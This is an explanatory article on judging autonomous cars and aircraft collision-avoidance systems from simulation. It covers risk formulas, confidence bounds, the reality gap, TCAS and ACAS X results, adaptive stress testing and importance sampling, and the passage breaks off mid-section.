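# Assessing Autonomous Systems from Software-in-the-Loop Simulation: Capabilities, Vulnerabilities, Risks and Live Tests

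## What a software-in-the-loop test is and what an assessment needs

A software-in-the-loop (SIL) test runs the control software of an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone or spacecraft, on ordinary computers, without the machine it will steer. A simulated world supplies the software's sensor readings and changes in response to its commands. Engineers use these tests to find faults early and to stage situations that would be too rare or too dangerous to arrange with real vehicles. Manufacturers and regulators also use the results as evidence about safety, which is a more demanding use. *Software-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, from the simulation group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGSIM), applies the term more broadly to any software that runs under simulated inputs for evaluation, and gives the example of a handheld display for combat operations.

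Each run produces a verdict on one simulated situation. An assessment must draw conclusions about a real machine in real use from thousands or millions of these verdicts, and most of the difficulty lies in that step.

### The kinds of test

The *system under test* is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose behaviour engineers want to assess. It may be the whole driving software of a car or only the module that plans the path. The setup around it can be more or less real, and the usual names for these setups have official definitions in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. (The Commission amended those rules in March 2026, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, and left these definitions alone.)

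In a *model-in-the-loop* test, developers run an algorithm as an abstract model on a general-purpose computer to try out ideas quickly. A *software-in-the-loop* test also needs only a general-purpose computer, but it runs the actual implementation, which can be complete and "very close to the final one". In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the final hardware of one vehicle subsystem, such as the brake control unit, runs its final software while a simulator supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, a real vehicle runs on a test track or test bed and reacts to surroundings that are at least partly virtual. Code that meets its deadlines in a software-in-the-loop test on a fast desktop may still miss them on the car's own processor.

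Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, mapped 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from reality, and they warn that labels such as SIL do not determine which parts of a setup are real. They instead describe each setup by six components: the scenario (road and weather), the other actors, perception, localization (estimating where the vehicle is), actuation (steering, brakes and the resulting motion), and the control computer with its software. Two SIL tests of the same car can differ considerably in these components. One team may feed synthetic camera images to the perception software, while another skips perception and gives the planner a perfect list of nearby objects, so a pass in the second team's test is no evidence about driving in fog.

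Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test they do, so when the car brakes, the gap to the car ahead widens and the simulated traffic responds. In an *open-loop* test, the system processes a fixed recording. If the recording comes from a human driver who braked for a car ahead, the gap widens on replay even if the software commands full throttle. Open-loop replay can therefore check whether the software detects the car and how it first reacts, but not whether a collision would have followed.

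### One run, step by step

A run starts from a *scenario*, a description of the surroundings, the other actors and how they behave over time, with numbers that testers can vary. One common scenario is the cut-in, in which a car in the next lane moves over just ahead of the car under test. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) describes a cut-in with four numbers: the two cars' speeds, the sideways speed of the car changing lanes, and the gap at the start. For example, the car under test might travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other at 22, with a sideways speed of 1 metre per second and a starting gap of 24 metres.

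The simulator first computes what the sensors would register with the cars in those positions and passes the result to the software. The software identifies the other car, estimates its speed and issues a command, perhaps to brake gently. A model of the vehicle converts the command into motion. Over the first tenth of a second, before the brakes have much effect, the car under test covers 3 metres and the other car 2.2, so the gap shrinks to 23.2 metres. The simulator computes the next sensor input from these new positions, and the cycle repeats about 300 times for half a minute of driving. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Shetiya, Vyas and Renukuntla, 2024) describes much the same cycle with hardware in the loop, where the control unit receives simulated sensor data and a simulated actuator responds to its signals.

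The simulator logs positions, speeds and commands throughout the test. A useful log also includes the software version and the settings of any random elements, so that engineers can replay a failure exactly.

The cut-in also shows how half a second of error in a simulated sensor can turn a fail into a pass. The cars close at 8 metres per second, so without braking they touch after three seconds. If the software brakes at once, a deceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared is just enough to prevent contact. The required deceleration rises to 2 metres per second squared after a delay of one second, 4 after two seconds, and 8 after two and a half seconds, which is close to what tyres can deliver on a good dry road.

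Finally, an assessment needs a pass or fail rule, which testers should set before the run. A simple one is that the cars never touch. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) shows how engineers write such rules as logical formulas over the whole course of a run. Its aviation example requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A computer can also use such a formula to calculate a margin, which shrinks towards zero as a run comes closer to breaking the rule and so distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. Some requirements are hard to express this way. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) contrasts a required following distance, which is given as a number, with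 the duty to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Someone has to work out which collisions those are before anyone can test for the duty.

### Capability, vulnerability and risk

*Capability* is performance across stated conditions. "Avoids contact in 99.98% of cut-ins at motorway speeds, on a dry road, in daylight" is a capability claim, and it has no definite meaning without its conditions. The widest conditions that matter are the *operating conditions*, the places, weather, speeds and tasks the system is meant to handle (regulators say "operational design domain"). Runs that support a capability claim have to include ordinary situations as well as the challenging ones testers often pick. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise adding common scenarios because challenging ones alone don't show how the system performs across its operating conditions.

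A *vulnerability* is a condition, fault or attack under which the system fails, such as a motorcycle that cuts in eight metres ahead with a low sun behind it. A single failed run is enough to identify a candidate, so the efficient method is to search for failures. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, in which an algorithm varies the disturbances in the environment until the system breaks the rule. They distinguish it from finding the most likely failure, which requires a model of how probable each disturbance is, and from estimating the overall probability of failure, which requires that model and a great many runs. These tasks are easy to confuse when reading results. A search that produces 500 failures in 1,000 runs may have found 500 versions of one situation that a car meets once in a century, so the count measures how well the search worked and can't be used as a failure rate.

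*Risk* brings frequency and harm together. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compute it by multiplying three quantities for each scenario and adding up the products over all scenarios in the operating conditions:

risk = sum over scenarios of (exposure × probability of failure × severity)

Exposure is how often the system meets the scenario. Suppose a car meets a cut-in once per 1,000 km, and the software fails in 2 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, sampled to match the mix of cut-ins on the road. Cut-ins then contribute 1/1,000 × 2/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per kilometre, or one every five million kilometres. If one in ten of these failures injures somebody, cut-ins contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ injury crashes per kilometre.

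Two failures are too few to estimate such a figure precisely. By the standard statistics of rare events, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2 failures. Even if the simulator were perfect, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from one failure in 41 million kilometres to one in 1.4 million. More runs would narrow that range.

More runs do nothing about a scenario that nobody included. The invented figures below add two other situations to the cut-in:

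| Scenario | Car meets it once every | Software fails in | Failures per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 1,000 km | 2 of 10,000 runs | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 500 km | 1 of 20,000 runs | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle | 100,000 km | 1 of 10 runs | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per km, or one every 770,000 km. Without the stopped-vehicle scenario, it falls to 3 × 10⁻⁷, or one every 3.3 million km. The estimate improves more than fourfold even though the car is just as dangerous. Omitting a scenario can only lower the total, because no term in the sum can be negative. A rare scenario that the software handles badly may add more to the total than all the common ones combined.

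Exposure is also hard to estimate, even within one type of scenario. De Gelder and colleagues took 2,916 cut-ins from recordings of traffic on German motorways and used two methods to estimate how probable each combination of their four numbers was. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump over every recorded cut-in and adds the bumps together. Normalizing flows use a neural network to reshape a simple bell curve until it fits the data. The team then simulated a rule-based driver model with 10,000 ordinary runs and 10,000 concentrated on dangerous cases. The estimated probability of a collision was roughly 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with normalizing flows, although the driver model and the recordings were the same. Collisions happen in extreme cut-ins, which are rare in any recording, and the two methods estimate the probability of those extremes differently.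 De Gelder and colleagues had no true value to compare against, so they could not tell which estimate was closer.

Recordings of human drivers may also misrepresent the traffic an automated car will meet, because other road users may treat it differently. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), an earlier risk estimate by de Gelder's group took its exposure from experienced drivers following a prescribed route. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of driving data released by the driverless-car company Waymo, found that 68.0% of cut-ins ahead of automated cars began with a gap under ten metres, against 51.8% ahead of human-driven ones. Cut-ins with a gap under five metres, however, were rarer ahead of the automated cars (9.1% against 14.4%). It is therefore unclear whether exposure from human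 driving makes the risk estimate too high or too low, and the answer could change with every revision of the car's driving style.

How much risk to accept is a separate decision. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes that, for each level of severity, no type of scenario should cause events at least that severe more often than a set rate per hour of use. These limits are easy to check one scenario type at a time, but they do not by themselves cap the total rate, since a hundred types just under the limit add up to nearly a hundred times the limit. The European Commission calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

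### Why live testing alone is too slow

We could avoid the whole calculation by driving the real system on real roads, counting accidents and comparing the rate with that yardstick. This kind of *live test* needs no simulator or estimate of exposure, but it does require enough driving, and a short derivation gives the minimum distance.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose the miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that 95% confidence still allows is the one for which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

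(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* miles without a failure, the strongest claim a tester can make with 95% confidence is that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

The same bound holds for simulated runs. Ten thousand cut-ins without a failure support a claim of fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. This does not rule out the 2 in 10,000 of the earlier example, because a system with that failure probability would have no failures in 10,000 runs about one time in seven.

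*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a developer's cars would have to drive without a death before the developer could claim that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

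This is the best case, since it assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet whose fatal crash rate is 20% below the human rate. Showing that difference with 95% confidence takes about 5 billion miles, and even a test that long has only a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. The distance grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, about nineteen times as far. Reported crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so the same comparison for a 20% improvement in them takes only 65 million miles.

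A larger fleet reduces the years of testing needed but not the miles. Kalra and Paddock called their figures optimistic because they treated the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. The calculation also assumes that the software being tested doesn't change, but developers revise it constantly. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that a revision can require new evidence, and that road testing exposes the public to the failures testers want to find. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need other methods, including simulation, and doubted that even these would show whether a vehicle was safe before its release.

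### The reality gap

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, so *n* can be very large, but a bound computed from them applies only to failures in the simulator. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two errors that result from it. *False confidence* occurs when the system passes in simulation but fails in the same situation on the road. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality.

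Either error can occur in the cut-in above. If the simulated radar detects the other car two seconds sooner than a real one would, the software has ample room to brake in simulation but almost none in traffic, so passing the test gives false confidence. If the simulated tyres grip too weakly, the car may hit the other vehicle in simulation when a real car would have stopped in time, which is a false alarm. False alarms are less dangerous, though engineers may end up looking for defects that the system does not have. An assessment can also get the total risk about right because a false alarm in one scenario offsets false confidence in another, but its list of vulnerabilities will then be wrong about both scenarios. A simulator is therefore better supported by results that agree with reality in each scenario than by agreement on the total alone.

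A visible difference between simulation and reality does not necessarily change a test's verdict. Simulated road markings may look crude to a person but have no effect on the software, while a small timing error that nobody notices may determine whether the car stops. Few studies can show which differences change a verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, and only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those 61 did not necessarily trace a change in verdict to its cause.

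Testers can build a simulator incorrectly or choose the wrong model to build, and these mistakes need different checks. Under the European Commission's definitions, *verification* of a simulation model determines how far it complies with its own specifications and equations. It includes looking for programming and numerical errors, and engineers can do it without a car. For example, if a run with time steps of a tenth of a second ends in a near miss, and the same run with steps of a hundredth ends in a collision, the larger step is too coarse.

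*Validation* determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. It requires comparing measurements from real vehicles or sensors with the same quantities from the simulator, such as how often the radar detects a motorcycle at a given distance, when the brakes begin to act, and how the speed then falls. A braking model that assumes dry asphalt everywhere may pass verification because its code and arithmetic are correct, yet still be badly wrong on a wet road. Engineers also use "verification" and "validation" for checks on the system under test, so a reader told that "the software was verified in simulation" cannot tell whether anyone compared the simulator with real measurements.

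A simulation is validated for a particular use, and that validation does not automatically extend to other uses. A team that has matched simulated braking to braking measured on a dry test track has grounds for relying on simulations of dry-road cut-ins at the speeds it measured. It has to run more track tests before relying on the simulation for rain or a new radar.

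## Aircraft collision avoidance: millions of simulated encounters

Airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision could be less than a minute away, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Since the 1990s it has run the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu and sXu for drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters. Engineers have had to judge all of them largely by simulation because mid-air collisions are so rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey by several of ACAS X's designers and their colleagues, puts the rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing from flying alone that a new system does no worse would take almost 2 billion hours without a collision, which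 is 26 years of flying for all the world's jets together.

TCAS follows hand-written rules and projects each aircraft's path forward in a straight line, while ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table that its designers computed in advance. For each combination of relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally and the previous instruction, the table holds a penalty for every possible next instruction. The designers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilots, strengthening an instruction or reversing it, then worked backwards from the moment of collision to fill in the table. In flight, the software issues the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

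### From radar records to artificial encounters

The scenarios for these tests come from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close to each other. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) tested TCAS with a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of American radar records, covering more than 24 million flight hours. A filter picked out 393,077 encounters from these records.

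The modellers describe each encounter by variables such as altitude, speed, vertical rate and turn rate, and fit two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables in which the distribution of one variable depends on the values of others, so it can represent, for example, that aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude. According to *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021), the first network covers the aircraft's initial position and motion and the second covers how these change over time. To make a new encounter, a computer draws a starting state from the first network, then successive changes in climb and turn from the second. It draws both tracks jointly if a controller is handling at least one of the aircraft, because controllers steer aircraft in relation to each other. For pilots who fly by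 sight, it draws the tracks separately.

The simulated encounters are new, but climbs, turns and speeds occur about as often as in the recorded traffic. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) points out that the models leave out where and when the recorded aircraft flew. A result for the whole country therefore may not hold over one busy airport.

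The simulator runs each encounter without collision avoidance and again with the software on one or both aircraft. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes the standard simulated pilot, who waits five seconds after the first instruction and then follows it. A run fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the separation rule in Corso and colleagues' aviation example. This event is called a *near mid-air collision*, and defining failure this way lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten.

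### The risk ratio

The usual measure of safety compares the two sets of runs:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Espindle and colleagues sampled 500,000 encounters to calculate the risk ratio for TCAS version 7.1. When both aircraft carried TCAS, the ratio was 1.59% if both pilots obeyed it and 9.61%, about six times as high, if one pilot ignored it. When only one aircraft carried TCAS, the ratio was 12.29%.

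A ratio this small rests on few failures. Without TCAS, 0.30% of the encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, which would be 1,500 out of 500,000. Suppose that 24 remain with TCAS on both aircraft, for a ratio of 24/1,500 = 1.6%. If we treat the two counts as independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/24 + 1/1,500) = 0.206

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.206), or about 1.5, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 2.4%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the count of 24.

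That interval was too wide to distinguish version 7.1 from version 7.0, whose ratio was 1.61%. Espindle and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often and corrects for this afterwards. They also ran the same encounters with both versions, so random variation in the sample affected both alike. In encounters where the two versions produced different vertical distances between the aircraft, the distance was larger with version 7.1 91% of the time.

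The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, but the risk ratio can also change with the encounter model. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft were in level flight, compared with 35% to 55% in a European model. TCAS works less well with aircraft that are climbing or descending, so the risk ratios were lower with the American model. American aircraft met each other far more often, once every 61 flight hours compared with once every 431 in Europe, so the modelled rate of near mid-air collisions was about seven times higher despite the lower risk ratios.

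The ratio also adds together two kinds of failure. In some encounters the system fails to prevent a near mid-air collision, and in others it causes one by moving aircraft that would have passed safely. Espindle and colleagues listed these separately, since an airline may well object more to the second kind.

Absolute rates from the same model need more caution. Multiplying the encounter rate by the probability of a near mid-air collision and the best risk ratio (0.0163 × 0.0030 × 0.0159) gives one near mid-air collision per 1.3 million flight hours. If one in ten of these were a collision, there would be one collision every 13 million hours, about fifty times the recorded rate for jet airliners. This gap doesn't prove the simulator wrong, because one in ten is an upper limit and the two figures describe different traffic, with many of the American encounters involving aircraft flying by sight.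 But it is a good reason to prefer the risk ratio, in which an error in the number of encounters cancels out.

### Safety against alerts

A designer can lower the risk ratio by making the system alert earlier and more often. But needless alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system, which may lead them to ignore an alert that matters. TCAS already produced many such needless alerts in dense traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between running simulations and adjusting the logic.

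Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that compare TCAS with a prototype of ACAS Xa:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of near mid-air collision, Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| The same, "SAVAL" encounters | 75,173,906 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
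| The same, "SA01" encounters | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts to level aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Reversed instructions | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

Engineers use the name SA01 for TCAS's slowness to reverse an instruction that has become wrong. ACAS Xa improved on both safety and alerts, which had been difficult to do by further tuning the old rules. However, the halving of alerts may overstate the improvement. The encounters behind that figure come from TRAMS, a collection that Espindle and colleagues used as a source of real encounters in which TCAS had issued an instruction. If encounters were included because TCAS had issued an instruction, the collection contains few situations in which ACAS Xa would alert and TCAS would not.

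### Searching for the most probable failure

At the rate in the first row of the table, random sampling produces one near mid-air collision with ACAS Xa in about 5,700 encounters. Random sampling can therefore estimate the rate, but it is a slow way to learn what goes wrong. Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, developed *adaptive stress testing* to look for failures directly. The FAA gave them the prototype as compiled software whose internal workings they could not inspect.

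Let *s* be the state of the simulated world at a given second and *x* the disturbance that occurs then. In these experiments, the disturbances were the pilots' own choices of speed, climb and turn when they were not following an instruction. The search tries to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

on the condition that the run ends in a near mid-air collision. The encounter model supplies the probabilities. The condition alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a pilot who dives at another aircraft at the last moment can defeat any system. Maximising the product favours failures that ordinary flying could produce.

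Lee and colleagues treat this as a sequential decision problem in which an adversary chooses the disturbance at each step. The adversary's reward for each step is the logarithm of that step's probability. At the end of a run, a near mid-air collision adds a bonus, and any other outcome brings a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward. Before the search has found any failure, the penalty steers it towards close misses.

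Because the software's state is hidden, the adversary picks *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, which allows the search to return to any earlier point by replaying it. The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, then works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to the start of the encounter.
2. At a point that earlier runs have reached, either try a new seed or reuse an old one. The number of seeds allowed grows with the number of visits (25 after 100 visits, with the settings Lee and colleagues used). Among old seeds, choose the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus for having had few tries.
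3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages for every choice along the way.
5. Save the list of seeds if its total is the best so far, and start again.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 such rounds on each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of those positions. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so an instruction to climb sent what was now the lower aircraft up towards the other. Other failures involved very fast turns, or pilots who first manoeuvred against the instruction. The team found no near mid-air collisions when they used random sampling for the same computing time on the same laptop.

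With three aircraft, the search found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, so all three flew at the same vertical rate and no gap opened. This flaw came from coordinating aircraft two at a time, so tests with only two aircraft could not have exposed it. The ACAS X developers already knew of the flaw and were working on it.

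The team also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. The search used 2,700 starting positions and found 28 encounters in which only ACAS Xa failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 failures happened because ACAS Xa alerted later than TCAS, which also reduces needless alerts.

These counts, like those of any search for failures, are not failure rates. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then had an algorithm steer each one towards failure. This is why the 18% for two aircraft is about a thousand times the probability in the first row of the table, which is for a somewhat later prototype. The researchers also give the probability *density* of the exact sequence of movements in each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings, which helps to rank failures within the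 same model. Calculating a failure rate would require adding up the probability of every sequence that ends in a near mid-air collision, including those the search never visited. Because the search did not cover every sequence, the 82 starting positions where it found no failure are not known to be safe.

The ranking also depends on the encounter model. Lee and colleagues thought sudden dives towards another aircraft were even rarer than their model implied, because a real crew would already have had a traffic warning. Engineers have since applied the method to driving software and language models. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) suggest it for early spacecraft simulations that take little compute.

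### Imperfect altimeters and pilots

The simulated sensors in that search had no errors, and the pilots always eventually obeyed. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that the official validation of ACAS Xa was too simple in a similar way. Analysts usually run each encounter with perfect altimeters and add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. In flight, however, the error is present from the start and can change the instruction. In one of Stroeve's examples, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot obeys. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa first instructs that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, the instruction is sometimes to descend faster instead, and the run ends in a near mid-air collision.

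Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters. The methods agreed on encounters where the aircraft flew straight. In the sets with turns or changes of vertical speed, putting the altimeter errors inside the simulation raised the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision by 6% to 8% for TCAS and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa. Stroeve tentatively suggests that the designers tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that used the simpler method, so its table came to depend on that method.

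Corrections of this size matter when the claimed advantage over TCAS is 17% to 20%. They can't simply be subtracted from that advantage, because Stroeve's encounters do not follow the frequencies of real traffic, and ACAS Xa still had considerably fewer failures than TCAS in several of the sets before the errors were introduced. Pilot behaviour had a much larger effect than the choice between the two systems. In one encounter, a pilot's slow response caused a near mid-air collision that did not occur when the pilot ignored the instruction.

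### What flying added

During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests. Crews always had to keep a safe distance, so the flights could not measure how often the system fails. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 93. Engineers used the flights to check and update the simulation tools, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find performance faults. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues give no figure for how well the flights agreed with the simulations, though the updates suggest differences to correct.

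Espindle and colleagues give one measure of how well simulated TCAS encounters match real ones. They took 518 encounters from radar recordings around Boston and tried to recreate them in their simulator. They reproduced the recorded TCAS instructions, along with the other aircraft nearby, in about a quarter of cases.

Routine flying has confirmed some simulated findings and revealed problems that simulation missed. European modellers discovered the SA01 weakness in early 2000. In January 2001, two airliners nearly collided over Japan, and people on board were injured. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. In both cases TCAS failed to reverse its first instruction, although at Überlingen one crew had also followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS. European monitoring from 2001 to 2005 found more examples. It also showed that a surprising number of pilots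 who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Simulations in which the pilot always obeys cannot reveal this kind of misunderstanding. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS warned of traffic 19 seconds before the impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) explains that TCAS does not give such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, a limit its designers chose to reduce needless alerts. The system worked as designed, and ACAS Xa has the same limit.

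Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, running each configuration at least 100 times with varying sensor errors. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), allowing TCAS to give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same lower limit cut it by more than 90%. A draft version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's system unchanged, cut it by more than half.

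Those percentages apply to one encounter and to pilots who obey within five seconds. They do not measure how many extra alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, or how often a sudden climb near a runway would create a new conflict. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X, and to require them only if they prove safe. That evaluation needs encounters as low as this one, in which the helicopter was at about 280 feet. The older radar-based models described in *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* began at 500 feet, but newer models, which use the positions that aircraft broadcast, go down to 50 feet.

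## Driverless cars in simulated traffic made more dangerous

Like the ACAS X team, developers of driverless cars find that random runs contain very few crashes and that adaptive stress testing gives no crash rate. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed a method that finds crashes and estimates their rate at the same time. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), they trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when these could cause a crash, then corrected the crash count for how unlikely such moves are in ordinary traffic. The correction is mathematically exact, but it relies on a model of ordinary traffic, which is hardest to check in the rare moments that lead to crashes.

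### Importance sampling

Let *x* stand for everything the surrounding drivers do in one run, from their starting positions to every later change of speed or lane. Let P(x) be the probability of *x* in ordinary traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the car under test crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per run is

p = sum over all x of I(x) × P(x)

Ordinary simulation draws *n* runs from P and estimates the crash probability *p* as the share of runs that crash. The relative standard error of this estimate is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when *p* is small. Since *np* is the expected number of crashes, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs if *p* is 10⁻⁶.

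Importance sampling, which Espindle and colleagues also used for TCAS, draws the runs from another distribution, q, in which crashes are more common. Each crash then counts as its *weight*, or likelihood ratio, W(x) = P(x)/q(x):

estimate = (1/n) × sum of I(xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

This works because, in the average over all possible runs, run *x* has probability q(x) and contributes I(x) × P(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of I(x) × P(x), which is *p*. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic.

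Suppose that 1% of the altered runs end in a crash, and that each crashing run is 10,000 times as likely as in ordinary traffic. Each crash then has a weight of 10⁻⁴, and the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate. The relative standard error is now √(0.99/(0.01n)), which falls to 10% after 9,900 runs. Reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would take about 10⁸ runs.

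### Unstable weights

That example gives every crash the same weight, but in practice the weights can differ enormously. Each decision by each driver multiplies a run's weight by the decision's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. Suppose this ratio is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per decision, reaching about 9 after ten decisions and about 5 billion after a hundred. Eight cars that each decide ten times a second make a hundred decisions in little more than a second. A few runs with huge weights then determine the estimate.

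An estimate can also look stable when it is wrong. Suppose half of the true crash rate of 10⁻⁶ comes from a kind of crash that the altered traffic does not make more frequent, so its weight is 1. An experiment of 10,000 runs has only a 0.5% chance of producing one of these crashes. In 199 experiments out of 200, the testers get an estimate of about half the true rate, with a narrow confidence interval. In the remaining experiment, a single crash pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The average over all the experiments is correct, but that does not help a team that runs only one.

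### Altering one driver at a time

The group's first answer was to change as little of the traffic as possible. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the simulator takes each move a nearby car could make and multiplies the probability that an ordinary driver would make it by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. It adds these products for each car and may alter only the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, all the drivers behave normally. Unaltered decisions have the same probability in both kinds of traffic, so their factors in the weight equal 1.

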